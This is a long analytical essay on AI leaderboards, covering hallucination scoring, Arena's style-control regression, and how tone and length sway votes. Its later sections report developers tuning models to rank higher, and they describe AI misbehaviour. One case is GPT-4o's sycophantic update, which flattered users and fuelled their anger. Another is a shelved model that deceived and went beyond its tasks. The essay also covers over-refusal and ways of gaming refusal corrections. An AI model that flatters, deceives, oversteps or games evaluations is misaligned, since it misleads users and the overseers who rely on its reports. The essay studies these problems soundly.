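The hallucination rate can get worse when a model improves. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that it got about 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or 57%. If it learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, on which it now abstains, the rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, while the net score would correctly rise by a point.

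This affects the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. If the index uses both percentages as published, that extra knowledge would add 0.10 points for accuracy but subtract 0.14 for hallucination. Counting the net score instead would avoid this flaw.

Even so, putting Omniscience in the main index goes some way towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for. The company added the test in version 4.0 of the index and dropped MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Another of the company's current tests, on legal work, gives no credit to a document with a serious invented claim, even if it meets every other requirement.

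Developers could try to beat such a test by training on its published questions, but Omniscience shows little sign of this. When the new version came out, 86 models' scores on the public questions differed from their scores on the unpublished ones by an average of only 0.2 points.

A model that admits it doesn't know an answer can also do well on Arena. Gemini 4 Argon was second there in the last week of November, and at the same setting its hallucination rate on Omniscience was 4%, meaning it almost always declined to answer when it didn't know. Arena's users probably ask few questions as obscure as those in Omniscience, so the model loses few votes by declining. It would lose more on a leaderboard made up entirely of hard factual questions if voters couldn't check the answers.

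## How length, formatting and warm tone raise a model's rating

Few prompts give a model a reason to refuse, but every answer has a length, a layout and a tone, so even a mild preference among voters for one style can affect every battle. On Arena, longer answers with more formatting win more often. Since August 2024, the site has been able to estimate how much length and formatting contribute to a model's score and remove that effect.

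### How style control works

Arena's ordinary scores come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no result depends on other facts. The result here is whether the left-hand answer won, and the only facts are which two models wrote the answers. Arena grew out of the research group LMSYS, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how the group added facts about the answers themselves:

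ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b + g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + g₃x₃ + g₄x₄

P is the chance that the left-hand answer wins, and a and b are the strengths of the left and right models. The four x terms measure how much the answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each g is a coefficient for how much that difference affects the vote. The software estimates one strength per model and one coefficient per feature, all at the same time. Without the x terms, this is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form, and one unit of strength equals about 174 Arena points.

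The differences are proportional:

x = (left − right) / (left + right)

A difference of 20 tokens gives an x of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20, so it matters much more when the answers are short. The software then rescales each x so that the four coefficients are comparable.

Suppose model A writes 600 tokens and model B writes 300, which makes x one third, and suppose the rescaling turns one third into 1. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If the two models are equally strong and format their answers alike, A's chance of winning is:

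1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) = 56%

Now let A write the longer answer in nine battles out of ten and B in the tenth, always by a factor of two:

| | Share of battles | Battles A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is twice as long | 90% | 56% |
| A's answer is half as long | 10% | 44% |
| All battles | 100% | 55% |

The ordinary regression uses only A's 55% win rate and puts A about 35 points ahead, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November. Style control also uses the first two rows, where the longer answer wins 56% of the time, whichever model wrote it. It therefore attributes A's whole advantage to length and gives A and B the same score.

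It can do this only because A's answers were sometimes shorter. If they were always twice as long as the other model's, it would be impossible to tell from the votes between them whether people liked A or liked long answers. In practice, Arena has hundreds of models whose answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so there is plenty to compare.

### Which models moved in 2024

Length had by far the largest effect. The table converts LMSYS's coefficients into Arena points for one rescaled unit of difference, and adds the coefficients that the group found when it left length out of the regression:

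| Feature | Coefficient | Arena points per unit | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

When length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length. Any feature missing from the regression can distort the other coefficients in this way.

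The correction moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, from a tie for sixth place with much larger models down to 11th and 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth, while a version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first. The shifts were similar on difficult prompts, where GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Length affected ratings most on average, but formatting mattered more for Claude 3 Opus. It rose only to 14th when LMSYS corrected for length alone, but to eighth when LMSYS corrected for formatting alone, presumably because it used less formatting than its rivals.

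Good presentation had plausibly been hiding the limits of the two small models, but the new ranks can't prove it. The regression would have lowered their ranks even if their longer answers had really been more useful.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the regression without style control the default again for search, after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it used the same technique to adjust for two biases unrelated to style, giving each its own coefficient. Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles, and in those battles voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

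### Length and formatting on another leaderboard

Arena's voters include many enthusiasts, who might have unusual tastes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard with more casual voters. They chat with a model of their choice in Scale AI's app, which occasionally shows another model's answer alongside. About 60% of them had voted in three battles or fewer. Most were highly educated, though, and 89% had been to college.

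These users also liked long answers. When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%, with users also able to call a tie. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Correcting for formatting raised OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

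The preference for longer responses is probably not specific to Arena, because two companies found it with different users and somewhat different measures of length. Neither ran an experiment, so it is still unclear how much of the preference is for length itself.

### Warmth, flattery and hedging

In April 2025 Arena extended style control to emojis and tone. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Its instructions were to judge only how the chatbot wrote, not whether the subject was cheerful or sad.

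Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers, which Arena defined as calm, factual and straightforward, lost to every other kind except negative ones. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking chatbots to insult them for fun and rewarding the one that does.

A win rate of 64% corresponds to a rating gap of 100 points, but a model might not gain that much by becoming more cheerful. These are raw win rates, so if the better models were also more enthusiastic, their quality would account for some of the wins. In the regression, which controls for which models were competing, a positive tone still had a strong positive effect.

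Correcting for tone, emojis and formatting together lowered the ratings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please voters. It also raised the rating of Claude 3.7, which wrote more soberly.

Arena's "negative" category covered answers that were slightly dismissive, frustrated or mildly critical. An answer that pointed out a flaw in someone's business plan could easily be labeled negative, along with answers that were merely rude. The 78% may therefore include some honest criticism that lost to encouragement, but the study doesn't separate such criticism from rudeness.

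Sycophancy, which is distinct from warmth, may not raise a model's rating, though the evidence is limited. Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 Arena battles using 11 features of the text, including scores for sycophancy and hedging. Predictions from these features alone ranked a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor, and the sycophancy score made no significant difference.

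With so many battles, even a small effect should have been visible, so whatever this score measures probably doesn't win votes. But all of Liu's features describe the surface of the text. They might detect "What a brilliant question!", but they are unlikely to detect an answer that agrees with a user's false belief in plain words. That second kind of sycophancy does more damage, and a voter who holds the belief is likely to mistake agreement for accuracy. Liu's result gives reason to doubt that gushing praise wins votes, but almost no evidence about whether agreement does.

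There is even less evidence on hedging. Liu reports no result for it. The closest evidence is an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, whose participants preferred an invented answer to an honest statement that the system couldn't answer. Voters may well be kinder to a hedged answer such as "probably 1987, but check", because it gives them a date, while an abstention gives them nothing. Whether Arena's voters punish stated uncertainty is an open question. It matters because hedging is among the easiest forms of caution for a developer to train away.

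### When style is a safety matter

Rewarding a warm tone is mostly not a safety problem. Some people find a warm tone tiresome and others find it helpful, and a leaderboard is supposed to reflect the majority's taste in such things.

Style affects safety when it changes what people believe or do. Suppose someone asks whether adding vinegar makes bleach clean better. One answer explains in two plain sentences that the mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas. The other praises the user's initiative and lists eight cleaning steps under bold headings, without mentioning the gas. The second answer is dangerous because it omits the warning, but its length and cheerful tone could win it the vote. Flattery harms people more slowly, by encouraging them in bad decisions. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of a problem of this kind.

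False confidence is harder to spot because a wrong date looks like a right one. Long answers also have more chances to be wrong. In July 2026, Arena reported an audit of more than two million factual claims from battles. On the text leaderboard, models made about five checkable claims per answer, and 87% were true. At that rate, an average answer contains about 0.65 false claims, and one with twice as many claims contains about 1.3. The longer answer looks more thorough, and a voter who can't check it has no reason to mark it down. Arena found only a weak link between a model's popularity with voters and its factual accuracy.

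Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that style control corrects for features that might lead people to choose a false answer, whereas an audit looks for the errors themselves. Style control makes no distinction between two answers with the same length, layout and tone, even if only one of them is wrong.

Adjusting ratings for a feature also only cancels the feature's effect and never penalises a model for using it. That seems right for emojis, but it is too lenient for flattery. A sycophantic model would lose the votes it gained through flattery but otherwise keep its rank, so a developer who liked how flattery affected customers would have no reason to remove it.

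### What the correction can get wrong

Longer answers may win because they are better. LMSYS gives the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question. The steps make the answer longer and more likely to be right, and the regression can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of correctness.

Estimating one strength per model helps with part of this problem. If a model's answers are good and long on every prompt, their quality counts toward its strength and doesn't inflate the length coefficient. But when a model writes a longer and better answer to one prompt than to another, the extra quality does inflate the coefficient. If half of the 0.249 reflects quality, a model that always writes twice as much as its rivals would lose 43 points to the correction, even though only about 22 came from how its answers looked.

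Some of Liu's figures suggest that length can be heavily confounded with quality. When Liu looked only at battles between models with similar win rates, the coefficient for word count fell by 76%. Much of the apparent appeal of long answers had come from strong models writing more. This is mainly a problem for Liu's regression, which, unlike Arena's, didn't include model strengths, but it shows how much such a coefficient can depend on which models are compared.

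Liu's conclusion that "formatting decides the winner" between evenly matched models is too strong. In those battles, the features ranked the winner higher 58.5% of the time, which is not much better than chance. Model identity ranked the winner higher only 53% of the time, but a result near chance is almost inevitable when the comparison includes only models with similar win rates.

Scale AI included loading time in its regression for SEAL Showdown and found that users preferred answers that took longer to arrive. The company suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor it didn't record could be responsible. The second explanation seems at least as likely to me, because few people enjoy waiting. An unrecorded factor could make length look attractive in the same way.

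Arena could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly shows voters either a short or a long version of the same answer, with the same facts in both. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, but Arena's tone study the following year was again observational.

Correcting for length can also penalize warnings, because they make answers longer. When a model adds a 60-token warning to a 300-token answer, the length-corrected regression, with the same rescaling as before, predicts that the longer answer will beat an equal rival 51.7% of the time. If voters don't care about the warning, the model wins only 50% of the time, and a model that added such a warning to every answer would be rated about 12 points lower. The ordinary regression would not lower its rating. The correction treats warnings like any other text, so it can discourage caution even when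 voters are indifferent to it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

The same coefficient also applies to every kind of prompt, even though a numbered list that suits instructions for changing a tyre would be out of place in a letter of condolence. Arena has accepted that search needs separate treatment, and medical questions or fiction may need it too.

The last weakness, and the one developers can exploit, is that style control covers only the features on its list. In 2024 those were length and three kinds of formatting. A year later, Arena found that tone also affected votes. A developer who can no longer gain by adding bullet points could train a model to sound more confident, open with a compliment or end by offering more help. Arena can add those features once it notices them, but that will usually be after the models have been ranked.

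### Treating refusal as a matter of style

LMSYS also mentioned "common words associated with refusal" as a feature that a leaderboard could correct for. Refusals lose votes even when they are right, so this correction would seem to relieve the pressure on cautious developers.

The correction would work as it does for length. In the earlier example, a model lost 8 points because it won only 10% of the battles in which it refused, instead of half. The regression would estimate that a refusal lowers the model's rating by about 380 points in the battle where it occurs and adjust for this, so the model would not lose the 8 points.

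But about 7 of the 8 points came from refusals of harmless requests. The correction would remove the penalty for those too, so a developer could let its model refuse anything faintly suspicious without falling in the ranking.

The correction could even reward a model for refusing hard questions. Suppose a model wins 50% of its battles overall but only 35% on the hardest tenth of prompts. Without the correction, refusing all of those prompts would lower its rating by about 17 points. With it, the rating would rise by about 11, because the refusals would hardly count and the rating would depend on the prompts the model does well on. Arena would then give AI developers the same incentive to avoid hard cases that report cards gave New York's heart surgeons.

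Separating harmful from harmless prompts avoids most of this. The regression would include a refusal feature only for harmful prompts, and voters would still judge refusals of harmless prompts as they do now. The model in the example would regain the 1.4 points it lost by refusing dangerous requests but would still lose 7 points for refusing harmless ones, which is roughly how a sensible leaderboard should score it.

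Someone then has to decide which prompts are harmful, and every error by an automatic moderation tool would either excuse an over-refusal or penalise a correct refusal. Counting words to find refusals would also miss those that give reasons without the stock apology, as well as most partial answers. A model could also put "I'm sorry, but I can't be certain" in front of a complete answer, and whenever that answer won, the regression would overrate the model by correcting for a refusal that never happened. A trained classifier like Pasch's would be harder to fool.

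Even a perfect version would only stop a model that explained how to grow anthrax from gaining on a rival that refused. It wouldn't lower the model's place on the leaderboard.

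## What developers have changed to rank higher

The case against leaderboards depends on three claims: that developers work to rank higher, that this work changes their models' refusals, caution or style, and that these changes make the models less safe. There is strong evidence that some developers work to rank higher, and one well-documented case of a developer changing a model's style for Arena. The evidence that safety suffered is much weaker. In the best-known case of a model that became too eager to please, the documented pressure came from the company's own users, not from a leaderboard.

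### Private tests and Arena's data

Singh and colleagues studied how developers used Arena, drawing on data from 2 million battles and examining 243 models from 42 developers. From January to March 2025, they also collected battles from the site and asked the anonymous models who had developed them. Models can answer wrongly, so the counts are approximate. The researchers attributed 27 unreleased versions to Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard. Reka, a small startup, had one, and they found none from universities.

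The timing of some releases also suggests that companies kept several versions ready. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead back the next day. Developing a language model takes longer than a day, so Google was almost certainly already testing its second model when OpenAI took the lead.

A company learns from private tests which version voters like best, and it also collects the prompts that Arena's users type. When Cohere went from testing one version to testing three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts help a developer prepare because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

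Singh and colleagues then measured how much a model could gain from such data. They gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training but took different shares of the examples from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

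| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model improved on Arena's kind of prompt but not in general. The results don't establish that, because MMLU tests knowledge, which practice at conversation would not be expected to improve much. The copies trained on Arena data may have become better at answering people's questions, which customers would also want.

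### Who is right about the gains

Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment could not show a gain of this size on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but a correlation among existing models may not hold once someone trains for the test. The experiment is good evidence that Arena's data helps a model with Arena's kind of prompt, but it doesn't measure how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard by using that data.

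The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score. They put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and at about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The two figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, because testing more versions gives a company more chances of a high score. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

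Arena's published margins of error support its figure. IT之家 reported that in early September 2026, models with about 3,000 votes had margins of 10 or 11 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of a little over 5. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions will, on average, score about 2.25 standard deviations, or roughly 12 points, too high.

Voters seldom find a company's test versions equally good. Cohere submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margin of error. It also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and nine other models ranked between them. A real difference between versions would remain even with more votes.

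Arena wrote that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements" and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is true only if whatever voters prefer makes a model better. Suppose a company tests 27 versions whose refusal rates typically differ by one percentage point, worth about 2.8 Arena points. Other differences that voters notice are typically worth 10 points, and luck is worth 5. On average, the winner will score about 23 points above the average version:

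| Source of the winner's lead | Points | Lasts after more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Other differences that voters like | 17.3 | Yes |
| Luck | 4.3 | No |
| Fewer refusals | 1.4 | Yes |

The 1.4 points mean that if the average version refuses 3% of prompts, the winner refuses about 2.5%. Most of the difference would probably be over-refusals, and one round of selection changes little. But the effect could build up if the company started each new model from the previous winner.

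Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. Arena answered that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Equal access would make the competition fairer but not the models safer, because more developers could then select versions in this way.

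Arena agrees with its critics that companies test model versions privately and use the results to choose between them, so at least some developers pay attention to their scores before a release. Neither side measured whether the chosen versions refused less or were less cautious.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta offered a model called Maverick for download and advertised an Arena score of 1,417. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable model.

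The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on Arena. Users soon noticed that the downloaded model performed differently, and Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. These showed that it consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

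Arena then ranked the version that Meta had released, and it came 32nd. Many models had nearly the same score, so the difference in quality may be smaller than 30 places suggests. The customisation clearly helped, though, and style control removed only part of its effect, moving the experimental version from second to fifth, still far above the released one. The rest of its lead must have come from things that the correction didn't cover, such as emojis and an enthusiastic tone, or from more useful answers.

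Meta said in its defense that it experimented with all kinds of versions, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Arena had not expressly forbidden custom versions, and Meta's name for this one on Arena included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed the uneven quality on services that had not yet set the models up properly. That may explain some of the complaints, but it can't explain why Meta had sent Arena a different model.

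Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit," as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama and was leaving to start his own company, so he was not a direct or neutral witness, but his account fits what Arena published.

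Maverick is the clearest example of a developer changing a model's style to rank higher, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. The published comparisons cover length, formatting and emojis, but not whether the ranked version refused less or gave fewer warnings. Meta also didn't release the customised version for download. People who relied on the ranking were misled about the quality of the model they were getting, which is a different harm from getting a less cautious model.

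The episode also hurt Meta. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. That gave other developers a reason not to do the same, but the harm came from being caught with two versions. A company that made its only version more pleasing would not run that risk.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

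On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o less safe. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and many millions of people used it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

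OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that do well on measures such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. One update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction and launch. The company later called this the wrong decision.

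The documented pressure in this case was user feedback. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither that statement nor its other account mentions a leaderboard. An earlier GPT-4o update had reached second place on Arena in late March, as Willison noted at the time, but nothing connects that result to the April changes. OpenAI had listed "fewer emojis" among the March version's improvements.

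The case is still relevant to leaderboards because people give a thumbs-up, like a vote on Arena, right after reading an answer and before acting on it. A developer that trained its models on Arena votes could plausibly get the same result. El and Zou's models became less honest when the only reward was for pleasing an audience, but that didn't show whether other rewards would have prevented it. OpenAI did use other rewards, and they didn't prevent the problem.

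A developer can end up with a sycophantic model even without a leaderboard, so a new model flattering its users more than the last one did is not by itself evidence that the developer was trying to rank higher.

### Why models refuse less

Several published comparisons show refusals falling, but they use different prompts, so they can't be combined into one trend. Meta reported that Llama 3.3 refused 7% of prompts on debated political and social topics, while Llama 4 refused less than 2%. In Scale AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless prompts than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers had several reasons for such changes that were unrelated to rankings.

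Meta said it made the change because leading language models had historically leaned left on contested topics, and it wanted Llama to present both sides without judging. It also said that Llama 4 was now comparable to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, so Meta clearly had competitors in mind.

The change would have done little for Llama's rank. If one in twenty of Arena's prompts concerned a debated topic, cutting the refusal rate on those prompts from 7% to 2% would remove refusals from 0.25% of all prompts. At the rate worked out earlier for refusals, that would add about 0.7 points. The one-in-twenty share is a guess, but even if it were four times as high, the gain would be under 3 points.

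Sales give developers another reason to reduce refusals. Kireyev found that users of several models were less likely to continue a conversation after a refusal, which a company that sells subscriptions would want to avoid even if no one ranked its models. Businesses that build products on a model also complain about refusals, because their customers blame them when the model turns down an ordinary request.

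Better training can also reduce refusals. A model trained with OpenAI's safe-completion method may answer the harmless part of a question that an older model would have refused entirely. A drop in refusals alone therefore does not show that a model has become less safe.

It is hard to tell whether a developer is trying to please customers or rank higher, because both goals mostly lead it to make its model refuse fewer harmless questions. Customers dislike these refusals, which also account for most of the points that a cautious model loses on Arena.

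A fall in refusals of dangerous requests would be more worrying, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's much higher risk score in the same tests may be an example. But the figures don't show whether the cause was a leaderboard, a flaw in training, a deliberate attempt to reduce over-refusal that went too far, or pressure from customers.

### A shelved model and a cautious leader

Developers sometimes withhold their most capable models over failed safety tests, despite the pressure to compete. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its tasks without checking back, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

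OpenAI probably lost something by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI also had room to rise on Arena's text leaderboard, where none of its models was in the top ten in early September.

A company can also change its process after a failure, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o update. At the time of the update, OpenAI tracked hallucination and deception but mostly didn't let them block a launch. In May 2025, it promised to start treating them as reasons to block one, and deception was one of its stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

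But restraint was relatively easy in this case. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, and it had gone straight to first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end development (building web pages and apps). It led the second-placed model by 35 points, so OpenAI could wait without much risk to its ranking. Deception and unauthorised actions also hurt paying customers, who might leave or sue. The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that served its customers well but gave strangers too much help with weapons.

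Anthropic's success on Arena is another possible counterexample, since the company presents itself as especially concerned with safety. IT之家 reported that its models held the top four places on the text leaderboard and seven of the top ten in the week to August 2, 2026. They did so again in the first week of September. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026) reports that by mid-October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had taken the lead with 1,525 points, ahead of Anthropic's best model with 1,507. In the week to November 22, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, entered in seventh place.

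Anthropic lost the lead because Google's new models scored higher. Anthropic's own best score had hardly changed from 1,509 in August. Its results show that a company with a strong public commitment to safety can reach the top of a vote-based ranking. They would be stronger evidence against the theory if Anthropic's leading models also refused dangerous requests more reliably than their rivals. The ranking doesn't measure this, and the company's reputation is a poor substitute for testing it.

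In early September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 1,493 points on the text leaderboard and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, a gap larger than their margins of error would explain. A company that cared most about this leaderboard would be unlikely to release a successor that did worse on it. In front-end development, however, Opus 5 had scored about 100 points more than Opus 4.8 in August. Anthropic seems to have put programmers' needs ahead of the tastes of Arena's general voters. This is evidence that text rankings don't determine what developers build, but not that Anthropic chose safety instead.

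### How researchers could test the link with safety

None of these studies and cases isolates the effect of rankings on safety. Singh and colleagues measured scores and win rates but no safety outcome. El and Zou measured false and harmful statements, but their models were competing for a simulated audience rather than a leaderboard position. The GPT-4o update is a documented case of a model becoming less safe, but no link to rankings has been documented. Maverick does have a documented link to rankings, with no documented decline in safety.

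A change in refusals would be relatively easy to measure. Researchers would give the same prompts to the old and new versions of a model and count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 3% to 2%, they would need about 3,800 prompts per version, which a computer can send in a few hours. They would also have to judge whether each answer gave a wrongdoer usable help, because a partial answer can be safe without being a refusal.

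Finding the cause would be harder, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of rankings from the effects of customers' complaints, politics and better training, which all changed over the same years. Researchers would need a case in which only the pressure to rank higher changed, or a comparison group that the change didn't affect. Researchers who studied surgical report cards had such a group in the states that didn't publish them.

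Arena's leaderboards for individual languages might offer a similar test. The site introduced a Chinese leaderboard around March 2024, when Chinese prompts made up 16.4% of the total, compared with 5% to 7% in 2023. If rankings weaken refusals, models should afterwards have become more willing to answer dangerous requests in Chinese than in languages without a leaderboard. Researchers could still run this test on older models that are free to download. It might miss a real effect, because a model that learns to refuse less in one language will often refuse less in others too. It could also show a false effect if developers were trying to attract Chinese-speaking customers at the same time.

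Developers hold the most direct evidence of whether they traded safety for ranking. A developer that tested 27 versions on Arena knows how each scored and which one it released, and it could measure how often each refused dangerous requests. If the high-scoring versions were consistently more permissive and the developer chose them anyway, that would link ranking to a loss of caution in a single decision. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the rejected versions disappear from Arena after the test.

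Even then, researchers would have shown only that the ranked model was more willing to give dangerous help. Whether anyone came to harm depends on who asked, whether the answer was correct and whether the person could have found it elsewhere. Researchers could follow heart patients whom surgeons had turned away because those patients appeared in hospital and death records, but no comparable records exist for people who act on an AI model's answer.

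## Rankings that score safety alongside usefulness

Leaderboards that ignore safety don't penalise developers for making their models more permissive, but several organisations now publish rankings that would. How well these rankings work depends on how they combine safety with usefulness, because different rules can put different models first on the same test results.

### Three models and three winners

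Suppose a tester gives three models 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones on similar subjects:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 79 |
| B | 85% | 95% | 90 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 50 |

Ranking models only by how often they refuse harmful requests puts C first, even though C is useless. The rule has no penalty for refusing harmless questions, so the easiest way for a developer to rise is to make its model refuse whenever in doubt. Scale AI's Fortress leaderboard uses this kind of rule.

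The plain average puts B first, even though B answered 150 of the harmful requests and A only 20. It penalizes answering a harmful request exactly as much as refusing a harmless one. A's developer could therefore raise the model's score by training it to answer 11 more of every hundred harmless requests, even if it also answered 10 more of every hundred harmful ones.

Setting a minimum refusal rate gives a third result. If the leaderboard admits only models that refuse at least 95% of harmful requests and ranks them by harmless requests answered, B drops out and A beats C by 60 to 0. B's developer has to improve refusals before anything else counts. A's developer gains most by reducing over-refusal, but has no reason to keep A's refusal rate at 98% and could let it fall to 95%. Models would probably bunch just above the minimum, much as English ambulance services recorded suspiciously many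 arrivals just within eight minutes. Luck also matters near the minimum, since on a test with 500 harmful prompts, a model whose true refusal rate is 94% would pass about one time in five.

The research organisation FAR.AI has published a minimum standard of this sort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking of four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards. The safeguards on two models held, but those on the other two could be bypassed for less than $300 each. The accompanying standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so no developer can call it impossible to meet, but it also can't require more than the industry has already done.

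A minimum safety score makes most sense for help with weapons, where one answer could contribute to many deaths and useful answers to other questions can't make up for it. Averaging safety with usefulness is good enough for crude jokes.

### How much extra weight refusals need

A weighted average lies between the plain average and a ranking by refusals alone. If w is the weight on refusals, the score is:

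w × harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × harmless requests answered

The winner among the three invented models depends on w:

| Weight on refusals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79 | 90 | 50 |
| 67% | 85 | 88 | 67 |
| 80% | 90 | 87 | 80 |
| 98% | 97 | 85 | 98 |

B ranks first until the weight on safety reaches about 73%. A then ranks first until about 97%, above which the useless C does. A ranking that counts refusals twice as much as harmless answers would therefore still put B first, even though B complies with 15% of harmful requests.

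The weight also determines when a developer can raise its overall score by trading one quality for the other. If refusals have weight w, giving up one point on refusals raises the overall score whenever it brings more than w/(1 − w) points on harmless answers. That threshold is one point under equal weights and four points when refusals count for 80%. There is no accepted way to choose the weight. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, and finds that no framework exists for dealing with such trade-offs.

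### Artificial Analysis's Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a ranking that scores safety alongside usefulness. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the Safety Index as a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests about the same type of harm. Refusals get more weight because the harms are grave.

Four of its five tests are versions of the public tests Fortress, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. At launch the index covered 56 models.

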